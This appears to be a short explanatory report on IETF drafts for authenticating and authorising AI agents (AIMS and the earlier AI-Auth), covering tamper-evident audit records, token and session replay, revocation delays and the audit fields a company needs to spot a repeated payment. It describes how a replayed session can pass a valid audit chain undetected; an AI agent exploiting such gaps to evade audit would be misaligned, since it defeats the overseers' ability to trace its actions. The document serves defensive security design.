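WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads, has adopted a draft on AI agents called AIMS. The draft is a new version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and replaces it. Adoption gives AIMS more standing than the individual drafts by Sahu and Sharif, but AIMS is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

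Zhao reports that AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident. That alone isn't enough to detect replay, because a whole session can be presented twice with its chain still valid.

The July text of the earlier draft, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), treats replay mainly as a problem for messages and access tokens. It requires implementers to consider the risk that someone will reuse a signed message outside its intended context. It lists common protections, including short lifetimes, checks for repeated identifiers and a link to a particular request, but lets implementers choose among them.

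Under the July text, a service that receives a warning that someone may have replayed a token should reduce access, for example by ending sessions or discarding stored tokens. Every service notified that a permission has been withdrawn must enforce the withdrawal "without undue delay". The draft sets no specific time limit, so each company has to choose its own exposure window.

Even with frequent checks, the minimum records in AIMS may not have enough detail to identify a repeated payment. Zhao notes that the seven required fields include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. Acme would therefore have to add the payee, the amount and a payment reference.
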